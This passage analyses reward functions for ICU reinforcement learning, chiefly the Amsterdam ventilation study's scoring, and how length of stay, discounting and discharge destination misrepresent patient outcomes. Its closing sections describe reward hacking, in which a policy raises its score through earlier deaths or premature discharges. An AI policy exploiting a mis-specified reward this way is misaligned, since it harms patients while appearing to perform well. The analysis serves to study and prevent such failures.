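Roggeveen and colleagues include discharge destination in their reward and partly correct for where the patient lived before. A patient who goes home earns 150 points. One who came from home and goes to "external care", meaning any healthcare facility, earns 50, and one who came from external care and returns there earns 10. Oddly, a patient who has lost her independence therefore earns five times as much as one who returns to external care. Destination is also nearly useless for judging the treatment of nursing-home residents, since most of them would earn 10 points whether their care was good or mediocre.

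### The Amsterdam reward table

An appendix to the Amsterdam ventilation study, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, gives the full terminal reward. The reward combines the points for discharge destination with points for the time of death and the time of leaving the ICU.

| Outcome | Within 3 days | Days 3–7 | Days 7–14 | Days 14–28 | After day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
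| Death in the ICU | −300 | −200 | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Death in hospital | −300 | −150 | −50 | −10 | none listed |
| Discharge from the ICU (survivors) | +150 | +100 | +50 | +50 | none listed |

The appendix describes the whole score as a substitute "absent more exact measurements such as Quality-Adjusted Life Years". A survivor can earn at most 300 points, half for leaving the ICU quickly and half for going home.

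Patient A left the ICU on day 10 and went home, which earns 50 + 150 = 200 points. Patient B, who had lived at home before, left on day 2 for a nursing home, which earns 150 + 50 = 200. B's eight fewer days in the ICU offset her not returning home, so the two score the same, although A goes on to have 6.0 QALYs and B 0.7. With an hourly discount factor of 0.99, B's 200 points would be worth 123 at admission and A's only 18, because A's arrive eight days later.

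The calculations below omit discounting unless noted. They are based on a published table and do not describe how any trained policy behaved.

An ICU death scores −100 points on day 20 and −300 on day 2. Those 18 extra days of life could amount to at most 0.05 QALYs, even in full health. They add 200 points in the table, while the difference between A's life and B's adds none. Compared with survivors who score 200, five deaths on day 20 lower the total score as much as three on day 2. Suppose that under one policy 10% of patients die on day 2 and the rest score 200, for an average of 150. Under another, 15% die on day 20 and the rest score 200, so the average rises to 155 despite 50% more deaths.

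After day 28, the penalty for an ICU death goes back up to 200, so a patient who dies on day 30 scores worse than one who dies on day 20. The appendix lists these values without explaining them. Perhaps the researchers wanted to discourage long stays that end in death, an aim many doctors and families would understand.

Deaths on the ward carry an even smaller penalty. A patient who leaves the ICU and dies in hospital on day 20 scores −10, compared with −100 if she had died in the ICU on the same day. A nursing-home resident who leaves the ICU after day 28 and eventually returns to her nursing home scores 10. The 20-point difference between her survival and the other patient's death is less than half of what a survivor gains by leaving the ICU on day 6 instead of day 8.

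The table also determines how many extra deaths shorter ICU stays can offset. If 20% of patients die in the ICU between days 7 and 28, and the others leave in the second week and later go home, the average score is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = 140. If every survivor left between days 3 and 7 instead, each would score 250, and the average would still be 140 even if deaths rose to about 31%. No ventilator setting could speed up recovery that much, but the same trade-off applies to small changes. Simha and colleagues instead report mortality and length of stay separately, because they see no straightforward way to combine them in a single number.

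Some of these sums depend on how one reads the appendix, which is ambiguous in several places. According to the appendix, the final reward is the sum of the values from the different categories, but the conditions are also described as "nested". The most natural reading is that one line applies within each category and the results are then added. If only the first matching category counted, A would score 50 and B 150.

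It is also unclear whether an ICU death receives both penalties, since it is a death in hospital too. If it does, the penalty is 600 points for a death on day 2 and 110 for one on day 20, so the score favours later deaths much more strongly. It is not clear from the appendix whether the days before a ward death are counted from when the patient enters the ICU or from when she leaves it. The calculations above assume they are counted from entry.

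The points for leaving the ICU go to "survivors after 28 days", which could mean patients who were alive on day 28. On that reading, a patient who leaves the ICU on day 2 and dies on the ward on day 35 earns 150 points and loses none, because no penalty is listed for a death that late. A patient who leaves the ICU for the ward on day 10 and then goes to a rehabilitation centre earns 100.

### Hourly points against final points

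The terminal reward is only one part of the score. At each hour, the models in the Amsterdam ventilation study also receive an intermediate reward, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$R = w\,R_{\text{intermediate}} + z\,R_{\text{terminal}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The largest intermediate reward goes to patients whose ratio of oxygen pressure in the blood to the fraction of oxygen supplied is above 300. A patient with a pressure of 90 mmHg on 25% oxygen has a ratio of 360. Each hour above 300 earns 3 points, which at a weight of 1 adds up to 72 points a day, whereas leaving the ICU one discharge band earlier earns at most 50.

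| Weight | Points per day with a ratio above 300 | Days needed to match the highest terminal reward (300) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 144 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 288 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 576 | 0.5 |

The average admission lasted 12.8 days. At four of the six weights, a patient with good oxygenation gains more points from one extra day in the ICU than she loses by moving into a later discharge band. At the two lowest weights, she loses more than she gains if that one day moves her into a later band. But even at a weight of 0.25, leaving on day 6 instead of day 10 gains her 50 discharge points and loses her 72 hourly points.

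Discounting makes the imbalance worse. At an hourly discount factor of 0.99, ten days above 300 with a weight of 1 are worth about 273 points at admission, while a terminal reward of 200 at the end of those ten days is worth 18.

A patient earns the points for a ratio above 300 whether or not she is on a ventilator, so a recovered patient waiting for a ward bed would keep earning them. A ventilated patient with a ratio above 300 loses 2 points an hour if her dead space (the air in each breath that reaches no working lung tissue) stays unchanged above 3 mL per kilogram of body weight, which leaves her with a net 1 point an hour.

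Patients with the worst lung function lose points for as long as they stay. A ventilated patient with a ratio below 150 and a high dead space loses 3 points an hour if neither changes. Over two weeks, at a weight of 1, the patient loses 1,008 points, more than three times the penalty for an ICU death on day 2. A patient who recovers slowly can therefore end with a lower return than one who dies early.

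Roggeveen and colleagues say that their way of testing policies under different weights requires each part of the reward to reflect a desirable outcome in isolation. Good oxygenation is desirable, but a sum of hours with good oxygenation also grows with the length of the stay, while the terminal reward is meant to make stays shorter. The two parts therefore conflict over length of stay, which the study uses as its surrogate for quality of life.

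The sepsis rewards mostly avoid this because they depend on changes in the patient's condition. Wu and colleagues subtract 0.125 points for each point by which an organ-failure score rises between two steps, and add the same amount for each point it falls. Only the net change counts over a whole trajectory, and the organ-failure score runs from 0 to 24, so this part of the return is at most 3 points in either direction, compared with a gap of 30 between survival and death. They also subtract a small amount whenever the score stays the same above zero, so the return slowly falls when a patient stops improving.

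EZ-Vent is closer to the Amsterdam design. Each step earns *b* points if blood pressure is within the target range and loses *b*/2 if it is not. A patient in range only half the time therefore still gains points over time, though the 48-hour limit caps the total. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind can favour treatment that keeps a patient safe without improving their condition.

Two of the Amsterdam hourly rules appear to reward changes in the wrong direction. For a patient with a ratio below 300, the appendix lists a penalty when the relative change is above +20% and a reward when it is below −20%. Since a higher ratio means better oxygenation, this appears to penalize improvement. The rule for low dead space also looks reversed, because it gives a reward for a change above +20% even though more dead space is worse.

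Both rules make sense if the researchers subtracted the new value from the old one, so that a positive change means a fall. They probably did, since this one convention explains both oddities, but the appendix doesn't define relative change. If they used the usual definition, the models learned from hourly rewards that favoured worsening lungs. The researchers offer their code on request, and it would show which definition they used.

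## What ICU length of stay does and does not tell about recovery

Length of stay has practical advantages as a surrogate for quality of life. Every ICU records when patients arrive and leave, so the measure doesn't depend on the sickest survivors answering a questionnaire. It is complete within weeks, whereas patient A's QALY total is final only after eight years. It also varies among survivors, so it distinguishes patients who would all receive the same +1 for leaving alive.

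Days in the ICU also matter in themselves. They are expensive, and a patient in an ICU bed may keep someone else from getting one. In *Long-term outcomes and clinical predictors of hospital mortality*, patients who stayed for at least 30 days made up 8% of admissions but accounted for 48% of occupied beds. For the patient, another day on a ventilator usually means more sedation, more muscle loss and a greater risk of infection.

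### Long stays and later health

Patients who stay longer in the ICU tend to do worse afterwards. Moitra, Guerra and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between ICU Length of Stay and Long-Term Mortality*, followed 34,696 Americans over 65 who had left hospital alive after intensive care. Of those who had spent one day in the ICU, 19.4% died within a year, compared with 57.8% of those who had spent 21 days or more. Each day beyond the seventh was associated with 4% higher odds of death, so 14 extra days correspond to about 73% higher odds. The risk rose steadily, without a sudden jump at any length of stay.

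*Prolonged intensive care therapy in nonagenarians admitted to the intensive care unit* found that 75% of patients in their nineties died within a year of a prolonged stay, compared with 55% after a shorter one. Steenhaut, Oeyen and colleagues (2018) followed 374 people who had spent at least eight days in a Belgian ICU. Of these, 16% died in the ICU, 39% had died after a year, and 62% had died after about seven years.

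Long-stay patients are often sicker when they arrive, which could explain much of why they do worse later. But the gap remained among Belgian patients matched on age, diagnosis, other illnesses and severity at admission. Five years later, 48% of those who had stayed at least eight days had died, compared with 36% of those who had left sooner. The survivors of long stays had weaker grips and walked 85% of the normal distance in six minutes, compared with 94% for the other survivors. Matching can only remove differences that existed at admission, though. An infection on day 4, for example, could both prolong a patient's stay and make an earlier death more likely.

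The evidence on quality of life is thinner. Rousseau, Dardenne and colleagues (2026), in *Health-related quality of life trajectories one year after COVID-19–induced ARDS*, studied 156 Belgian survivors of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. They closely resemble the patients in the Amsterdam ventilation study, but their median ICU stay was much longer, at 26 days. Those with longer stays had lower EQ-5D scores 90 days and one year after leaving the ICU, but improved more in between. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that length of stay may not be enough to show who needs follow-up care.

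Patients with low scores have more room to improve, which helps explain the larger improvement after longer stays. Patients whose scores rose started from a median of 0.65, and those whose scores fell started from 0.90. Another 15 patients counted as not improving because their scores stayed the same, but their median was already 1, the highest possible. QALYs depend on the level of health over time, and that level was still lower after longer stays.

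Length of stay is a weaker surrogate for comparing patients with different diagnoses. In the Dutch study by Porter and colleagues, the median ICU stay was 7.6 days for patients with respiratory disease and 1.9 days for trauma patients. A year later their median scores were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.82. Compared with before admission, the respiratory patients had gained 0.17 on average and the trauma patients had lost 0.13. A reward for short stays would therefore rate the trauma care more highly, even though those patients lost the most health.

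Health before admission often matters more than the ICU stay. *Frailty influences clinical outcomes in critical patients* split 335 patients at the median stay of five days. Among frail patients, 35.1% died within six months of a short stay and 62.5% after a long one. Among patients who were not frail, the figures were 14.9% and 24.4%, so those with long stays were more likely to survive than frail patients with short ones. In Sweden, *Pre-existing disease* examined earlier illness and factors from the ICU stay among 980 survivors, and found that earlier illness was the most important for long-term quality of life.

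The link also seems to weaken among patients who are all very ill. *Long-term outcome of prolonged critical illness* (Laupland, Ramanan and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,157 Australians who had spent at least 14 days in the ICU and found no link between even longer stays and later death. *Four year mortality and quality of life after ICU treatment* found no significant difference in ICU stay between Covid-19 patients who died from one month to four years after admission and those who survived. With only 44 such deaths, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In *ICU Length of Stay Patterns and In-Hospital Mortality*, stays of more than five days were associated with more hospital deaths, but not after the analysis adjusted for other predictors such as ventilation and dialysis.

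These null results matter for the Amsterdam ventilation study because all of its patients needed a ventilator. Much of the association in the American data comes from comparing people who spent a night under observation with people whose organs had failed for weeks. That comparison provides little evidence on whether a ventilated Covid-19 patient who leaves on day 12 is better off than one who leaves on day 15.

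### Why patients leave when they do

Recovery is only one reason a patient leaves the ICU on a particular day. A patient who is ready on Friday may wait until Monday because the ward is full. Another may leave a day early because an emergency patient needs the bed. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*, list patients' demands, management culture, individual clinicians' preferences and profit among the influences on discharge. They also suggest that computer recommendations could encourage doctors to discharge patients outside normal ward rounds, since the timing of rounds delays some discharges.

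Discharge rules differ between hospitals as well. Simha and colleagues cite a survey of clinicians in 40 countries in which only about half of the ICUs had a discharge protocol. Some hospitals have an intermediate ward for patients who still need close monitoring, while others must keep them in the ICU. When a hospital transfers a patient to another ICU, the first ICU's record ends at the transfer, so three weeks of intensive care can appear as a four-day stay.

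Decisions to withdraw treatment also shorten stays. If two hospitals treat identical patients with hopeless brain injuries, and one stops treatment after three days while the other waits for ten, their average stays for these patients will differ by a week even though the patients' health outcomes are the same.

These influences, like those on discharge destination, can be connected with treatment. During a Covid-19 wave, overworked staff might set the oxygen high to avoid frequent adjustments, and a shortage of staff and beds might also lead them to discharge patients early. An algorithm that rewards short stays could then attribute the early discharges to the high oxygen. The discharge bands in the Amsterdam reward add to the problem because one night's wait for a ward bed can lower a survivor's reward by 50 points.

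Readmissions distort average length of stay further if researchers count each admission separately. A patient who is readmitted then has two short stays, so the average can be shortest for patients whose discharge failed. Lejarza and colleagues cite a review that found mortality as high as 40% among readmitted patients, compared with 3.6% to 8.4% among others.

### Dying early makes a stay short

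A patient who dies in the ICU on day 2 has the same length of stay as one who recovers and leaves that day. Statisticians call death a *competing event* here because it prevents the event of interest, leaving the ICU alive. *Predict models for prolonged ICU stay* examined hospital deaths in a Japanese cohort, adjusting for severity of illness. Compared with a one-day stay, the odds of death were 1.53 times as high after two to seven days and 4.23 times as high after 22 days or more. But they were also 2.35 times as high for patients recorded as staying zero days, a group that includes many whom intensive care could not save.

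Leaving the dead out of the average does not solve this. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients leave the ICU after 5 days and the other 20 after 30 days. The mean stay is

$$\frac{80 \times 5 + 20 \times 30}{100} = 10 \text{ days}$$

If the 20 patients with long stays die instead, the mean stay among survivors halves to 5 days, even though nobody has recovered faster. If those 20 patients die on day 2 and their stays are included, the mean for all 100 patients is even lower, at 4.4 days.

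The Amsterdam reward avoids the crudest form of this error because it gives points for leaving early only to survivors and penalizes deaths separately. Researchers face the same problem when they compare how quickly patients recover in clinical trials, and they have tried to solve it by combining survival and recovery time in one number.

### Counting free days

The usual method counts the days a patient is alive and free of something undesirable. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* traces the idea to 1992. *Ventilator-free days* normally cover the first 28 days. Patients who die within that period score zero, as Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti (2024) explain in *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome*. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* defines *ICU-free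 days* similarly, as days alive outside the ICU, with zero for anyone who dies during the stay or remains in the ICU for 28 days or longer.

One way to write this comes from *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials*. Let $\theta$ be the day on which a patient comes off the ventilator alive, and treat it as infinite if the patient dies while still on it. Then

$$\text{ventilator-free days} = 28 - \min(\theta, 28)$$

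A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10 scores 18, and one who dies on it scores 0, so an early death is no longer counted as a quick recovery. The average score over all patients equals the area under a curve showing the share of patients who have come off the ventilator alive by each day up to day 28.

Researchers disagree on how to score a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20. *Relevant Outcomes in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Studies* notes that the score could be 10, for the days alive without a ventilator, or 0, because the patient was dead by day 28. The formula above would give 18, because the patient was alive when ventilation stopped.

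The score also doesn't reflect how much worse death is than a long stay. In the example of 100 patients, the 80 who leave after 5 days have 23 ICU-free days each, and the 20 who leave after 30 days have none, so the average is 18.4. If those 20 die, the average is still 18.4, because a month in the ICU and death both score zero. If ICU-free days were counted to day 60 instead of day 28, the 20 deaths would lower the average from 50 to 44, so their effect on the score depends on the length of the window.

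Shorter stays can also offset deaths in the average number of ICU-free days. Suppose ICU-free days are counted over 28 days, with zero for patients who die. If 20% of patients die and the rest leave after 10 days, the average is 0.8 × (28 − 10) = 14.4. The average is also 14.4 if 25% die and the rest leave after 8.8 days. Five more deaths per 100 patients therefore leave the average unchanged if the survivors leave 1.2 days earlier.

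Supporters of free days reply that a trial can detect a benefit with fewer patients when it uses more information than survival alone. This is a good reason to use free days if a treatment improves both survival and speed of recovery, because the two effects add up. If the treatment improves one but worsens the other, the combined measure hides the conflict, and researchers must look at deaths separately to find it.

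*Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* discusses the *win ratio*, among other methods. It compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other, first on survival and then, if both survived, on time on the ventilator. Survival takes priority within each pair, but a treatment with more deaths can still win more pairs than it loses. Suppose 25% of patients die in the treated group and 20% in the control group. The treated patient wins on survival in 15% of pairs and loses in 20%. Both survive in 60%, and if the treated patient comes off the ventilator sooner in three fifths of those, treatment wins 51% of all pairs and loses 44%.

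*Days alive and at home* count time after hospital too, typically over 30 or 90 days. The measure comes closer to what patients want, and administrative records can often supply it. Here is how the measures score four patients, of whom A and B are the two from earlier:

| Patient | Length of ICU stay | ICU-free days to day 28 | Days alive and at home to day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home from the ICU on day 10 | 10 | 18 | 80 |
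| B: nursing home from day 2 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Died in the ICU on day 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left the ICU on day 30, home on day 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

Length of stay ranks B and the patient who died tied for first. ICU-free days separate those two but still rank B above A. Days at home is the only measure that ranks A first, but it gives B the same score as someone who died. It shares the weaknesses of discharge destination, and researchers must decide whether a death on day 80 cancels the earlier days at home. It also covers only 90 days of A's eight years.

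Even a count that runs to 90 days may give a misleading picture of recovery, because it stops near a low point in patients' physical quality of life. Cuthbertson, Roughton and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of life in the five years after intensive care*, followed 300 British patients. Their physical quality of life was lower at three months than before the illness, had recovered at twelve months, and later fell again.

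### Short stays and treatments that shorten stays

The cohort studies found only that patients with short ICU stays tend to do better than those with long ones. A reward for short stays assumes that treatments which shorten stays make patients do better, which can be false even if the cohort finding is true.

In the American figures, each ICU day beyond the seventh is associated with 4% higher odds of death within a year. If the extra days caused this increase, moving a patient to the ward ten days earlier would cut her odds of dying within a year by about a third. That is implausible. She stays in the ICU because she is ill, and she would be just as ill on the ward, with fewer nurses to care for her.

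The American statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. For a treatment $Z$, a surrogate $S$ and the outcome that matters $T$, the central condition is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The surrogate must be related to the outcome, and once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome any better. If both conditions hold, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome shows up in the surrogate, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome.

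Suppose patients who leave an ICU on day 8 live 5 QALYs on average, and those who leave on day 10 live 4 because they were more seriously ill. A new rule then discharges the day-10 patients on day 8. Their prospects have not changed, so they still live 4 QALYs on average, but anyone judging by length of stay would expect 5. Prentice's condition fails because the outcome after an eight-day stay depends on which rule was in force.

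Suppose that leaving early harms these patients slightly, so that they live 3.8 QALYs. The rule then makes outcomes worse, even though it shortens stays and shorter stays went along with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It can arise because something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as severity of illness does here, or because a treatment harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't reflect. It can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients but the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others.

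Prentice's condition is very strict, because hardly any surrogate carries the whole effect of a treatment and no trial can prove that the remaining effect is exactly zero. Many statisticians therefore prefer to collect many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. This tests the right relationship, but it needs trials that measured both. For length of stay and QALYs, that means following ICU patients for years after randomisation. The result would still apply only to treatments similar to those in the trials, so a link established for sedatives might not hold for ventilator settings.

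### Better oxygenation and more deaths

In a famous case from ventilation, a surrogate favoured the worse treatment. In 2000, the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, published a trial of 861 patients with ARDS or a milder form of lung injury. Doctors had traditionally given large breaths of about 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which opened more of the lung and kept blood gases closer to normal. The trial compared these with breaths of about 6 millilitres per kilogram.

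The ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen supplied averaged 176 with large breaths and 158 with small ones on day 1, and 177 and 160 on day 3. Large breaths, the traditional treatment, were better by that measure, but 39.8% of the patients who received them died, compared with 31.0% of those who received small breaths. Large breaths improve oxygenation for a few days but overstretch the inflamed lung, and the oxygen ratio does not reflect the damage. Roggeveen and colleagues' models are rewarded hourly for the same ratio. They don't recommend breath size, but the pressure they recommend can also raise oxygenation by opening the lung.

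Patients who received small breaths also had more ventilator-free days, 12 against 10, so the composite and survival improved together. Only the composite improved in a later ARDS Network trial, published in 2006, which tested the steroid methylprednisolone in patients whose ARDS had lasted at least a week. Patients on the steroid had 11.2 ventilator-free days against 6.8 with placebo, but about 29% of each group had died after 60 days. Among the few who started treatment two weeks or more after onset, 35% died on the steroid and 8% on placebo. The subgroup was small and the exact figures are uncertain, but coming off the ventilator sooner clearly did not improve survival.

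A third trial, led by Cavalcanti and published in 2017, tested one of the settings that the Amsterdam models recommend. Of its 1,010 patients with ARDS, one group received brief high-pressure manoeuvres to reopen the lung, followed by a higher PEEP fitted to the individual, and the other received a low PEEP. After 28 days, 55.3% of the high-pressure group and 49.3% of the low-PEEP group had died. Length of ICU stay did not differ significantly, so comparing the strategies by length of stay alone would have missed the difference in deaths.

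### When hospitals shortened stays on purpose

In 1983, Medicare stopped reimbursing American hospitals for the costs of each admission and began paying a fixed price for each diagnosis, so hospitals had to cover the cost of each extra day themselves. The reform applied to whole hospital stays, not only to intensive care, but it shows what happens when hospitals have a strong reason to discharge patients sooner.

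Researchers at the RAND Corporation compared 14,012 Medicare patients with five common conditions who were hospitalized before or after the change. Stays became 24% shorter, and deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. But deaths within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell only from 16.5% to 15.4%, and deaths within 180 days were almost unchanged at 29.6% and 29.0%. Much of the fall in hospital deaths therefore came from patients dying elsewhere.

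The same project found that among patients who went home, the share with an unresolved medical problem, such as a new fever or an unstable heartbeat, rose from 10% to 15%. Patients with such problems were more likely to die in the next 90 days (16% against 10%). Among people who had come from home, 4% more did not return there directly. Overall survival did not get worse, but treatment also improved during those years, so the comparison cannot show whether patients would have done better with the old lengths of stay.

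Some patients fared much worse than average. At one hospital in Indiana, the mean stay after a hip fracture fell from 21.9 to 12.6 days, while the share of patients still in a nursing home a year later rose from 9% to 33%. A single hospital may be unusual, and the RAND researchers found an increase of only 1 percentage point in prolonged nursing-home stays across all their conditions. Still, hip-fracture patients must learn to walk again, and the shorter stay gave them less time to do so in the hospital.

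In the ICU, pressure to discharge patients early more often comes from the need to free a bed for the next patient. A British study found that 6% of ICU discharges in the late 1990s took place at night, more than twice the share a decade earlier. Staff judged 43% of the night discharges premature, compared with 5% of daytime ones. After adjustment for illness, the odds of dying in hospital were about a third higher for patients discharged at night. These patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, but it is hard to think of a medical reason to move someone to a ward at night.

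American data are more reassuring. In a study of 200,730 patients in 155 ICUs, patients left about six hours sooner when the unit was busiest than when it was quietest. They were slightly more likely to return to the ICU, but no more likely to die in hospital. Perhaps doctors under pressure mostly moved out patients who could have left earlier anyway. These results can be consistent with the less reassuring ones, since moving a stable patient in the afternoon is very different from moving an unstable one at night.

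Some treatments shorten stays and clearly help. In a 2008 trial of 336 ventilated patients, staff tested every morning whether each patient could breathe alone, and in one group they stopped the sedatives first. The median ICU stay was 9.1 days in that group and 12.9 days in the other, and 44% had died after a year compared with 58%. Trials of faster recovery after heart surgery have also shortened ICU stays without a detectable rise in deaths, although these deaths are so rare that a small increase would be hard to detect.

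Simulations suggest that discharge could also come sooner. Simha and colleagues tested a rule that discharges patients unless they show specific danger signs. In their model, the rule reduced the median ICU stay from 2 days to half a day, and deaths within 90 days from 19.1% to 18.0%. But after the first 12 hours, fewer than ten patients at a time had left the ICU when the rule would have discharged them, so these estimates depend largely on the model's assumptions. The model also predicted 86% mortality under a very cautious rule, which Simha and colleagues take as a sign that its estimates for long stays are too extreme.

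Lejarza and colleagues report that their discharge policy would reduce readmissions by about 2% and the average stay by about a day. In another model they cite, lengthening the average stay from 3.33 to 3.55 days reduced the risk of readmission from 32% to 28%. Neither result comes from a trial, and fewer readmissions would not by themselves show that patients live longer or better.

Doctors decide when patients leave the ICU, so a ventilator policy cannot shorten stays simply by discharging them. If it shortens stays by helping lungs heal, the daily pause in sedation is a fair comparison. But doctors also consider the ventilator settings when judging who is ready to leave. If a ward accepts patients on up to 40% oxygen, a policy that lowers the oxygen from 45% to 40% can make a patient eligible for discharge a day earlier, even if their lungs have not improved.

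## What a policy can gain from a mis-specified terminal reward

A reward is *mis-specified* if it ranks some policies differently from the outcome it stands for. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy achieves a higher return on such a reward while patients do worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the algorithm selects for higher return, however it is achieved. The examples below use invented patients to show which incentives follow from the reward formulas. They do not report what a trained policy did in a hospital.

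### A price for every day

The most direct way to reward short stays is to subtract $c$ points for each day in the ICU and $D$ points for a death. Some published rewards include a similar penalty for time. Prasad and colleagues built a system in 2017 that recommends when to take patients off the ventilator, and Liu and colleagues report that its reward penalises every additional hour of ventilation.

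A survivor who leaves on day $s$ scores $-cs$, and a patient who dies on day $d$ scores $-cd - D$. The death scores higher if

$$D < c\,(s - d)$$

With $c = 10$ and $D = 100$, a patient who leaves the ICU alive after 20 days scores −200 and one who dies on day 2 scores −120. Any survivor who stays longer than 12 days scores lower than the patient who died. The average admission in the Amsterdam ventilation study was longer than 12 days, so this would apply to many ordinary recoveries.

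A bonus for survival has the same effect as a larger $D$. If no stay exceeds 60 days, $D = 600$ is enough to rank every survivor at least as high as every patient who dies. But a policy's average return is $-c$ times the mean stay minus $D$ times the death rate, so a policy can still increase its return by shortening stays even if more patients die. Shortening the mean stay by a day offsets 10 extra deaths per 100 patients at $D = 100$ and 1.7 at $D = 600$.

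The penalty for death would be much larger if it were based on QALYs. Patient A, who went home on day 10, lived for another eight years, or about 2,900 days. Even if we count a day in the ICU as completely lost, her death would have been about 2,900 times as great a loss as one more ICU day. With $c = 10$, $D$ would have to be about 29,000, and a day off the mean stay would then make up for only 0.03 deaths per 100 patients. ICU days have other drawbacks, but it is hard to see how these could justify a ratio of 10 to 1.

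If the training records contain no deaths, an algorithm cannot learn that dying ends the hourly penalty, or which decisions kill patients. This applies to the work of Prasad and colleagues, who, according to Romero-Hernández and Camara, used records from 2,464 patients whom the hospital had successfully discharged.

Dividing by length of stay creates the opposite incentive. Romero-Hernández and Camara divide each hour's pain penalty by the number of hours in the stay, so that long stays don't accumulate larger penalties. Before discounting, a day of maximum pain then adds half the full penalty in a two-day stay but only a tenth in a ten-day stay. Eight extra days without pain improve the score, even though the patient suffered just as much.

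### Discounting as a hidden price

Discounting favours short stays even when the reward depends only on survival, and a policy can gain more return from shorter stays than it loses from many additional deaths. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a terminal reward keeps 30% of its value after 5 days and 9% after 10.

Suppose survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, the values that VentAI uses in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. Under one policy, 65% of patients survive and every stay ends on day 5. Under another, 90% survive and every stay ends on day 10. Seen from admission, their values are

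$$(65 - 35) \times 0.99^{120} = 9.0 \qquad (90 - 10) \times 0.99^{240} = 7.2$$

The first policy wins with three and a half times as many deaths.

The size of the incentive depends heavily on γ. The last column below gives the mortality at which a policy with stays one day shorter would have the same value as a policy with 10% mortality.

| Hourly γ | Value left after 5 days | Value left after 10 days | Mortality that a one-day-shorter stay offsets |
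|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 9% | 18.6% |
| 0.999 | 89% | 79% | 10.9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 98% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Nanayakkara used γ = 0.999 with hourly steps and a final reward of plus or minus 1. At that value, the policy with 90% survival scores 62.9 on the scale of 100, well above the other policy's 26.6. A policy can still gain by trading almost one extra death per 100 patients for each day saved, which few doctors would accept if asked directly.

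For patients who die, discounting favours a later death. At γ = 0.99, a death on day 2 lowers the return at admission by 62 points and a death on day 10 lowers it by 9, so delaying death by eight days gains 53 points. Discharging a patient alive on day 10 who would otherwise have died that day gains only 18. In QALYs, the eight-day delay is worth at most 0.02, while patient A's survival was worth 6.

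When survival earns as many points as death loses, the expected final score is positive if the patient has a better than even chance of surviving, and negative otherwise. With discounting, the algorithm therefore gains by shortening the stays of patients with good prospects and prolonging the stays of those who will probably die. This 50% threshold has no medical meaning. If survival earned 200 points and death 0, an undiscounted ranking of policies would not change, because the gap between the two outcomes would be the same. With discounting, the threshold would disappear, and delaying a death would gain nothing. But a shorter stay would then offset a larger increase in mortality. At γ = 0.99, shortening a stay by one day would offset an increase from 10% to 29%.

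Researchers could avoid all this by setting γ to 1, since every ICU stay ends and the return is finite anyway. Nanayakkara points out that the usual mathematical guarantees need a discount, and proposes one with a clinical meaning. In place of a fixed γ he uses the patient's chance of surviving the next hour:

$$Q(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is the probability that a patient in state $s$ dies within an hour of treatment $a$, and $Q$ is 1 if the patient leaves the ICU alive and 0 if she dies. Multiplying the hourly survival probabilities, $1-h(s,a)$, gives the probability of surviving the whole stay. The two policies in the example would score 0.65 and 0.90, regardless of how long the stays lasted.

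The method depends on good estimates of $h$, which is very small. Only 0.07% of the hourly states in Nanayakkara's sepsis records were death states, so he oversampled them to train the network that estimates $h$. Oversampling tends to make the estimated risk too high unless researchers correct for it. If the estimate is too high by 0.001 in every hour, the product shrinks almost exactly as it would with γ = 0.999, and the incentive for short stays returns.

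### Moving patients across a line

When a reward penalizes deaths only up to day $W$, a policy's expected penalty is the penalty for each death, $D$, times the share of patients who die by then. With a 90-day window, a treatment that delays a death from day 89 to day 91 avoids the whole penalty by adding two days of life, but delaying a death from day 91 by ten years doesn't change the penalty.

The start of the window also matters. Romero-Hernández and Camara use a 30-day window that starts at discharge. A patient who will die on day 38 counts as a death if she leaves on day 10, because her window runs to day 40, but as a survivor if she leaves on day 5, because her window closes on day 35. A window that starts at discharge therefore gives a policy credit for discharging dying patients sooner. One that starts at admission does not, because its end doesn't depend on the discharge date.

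Discharge destination is a category rather than a length of time. Suppose the reward is 100 points higher for a patient who goes home than for one who goes to a rehabilitation centre. A policy can gain those points by choosing treatment that helps the patient recover enough to manage at home, or by sending her home when she still needs rehabilitation. If 30 of 100 patients need rehabilitation, sending those 30 home instead raises the average reward by 30 points. Any falls and readmissions that follow don't lower it unless the reward includes them.

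### Which gains are within a policy's reach

An incentive affects a policy only if the policy has actions that can exploit it. A ventilator policy, unlike a discharge policy, cannot directly change the length of a stay, though it can do so indirectly.

| Gain in score | Ventilator policy | Discharge policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter stay | Helps the lungs heal, or reaches the settings that a ward accepts | Discharges the patient |
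| Early death in place of a long stay | Stops ventilation, or chooses harmful settings | Discharges an unstable patient |
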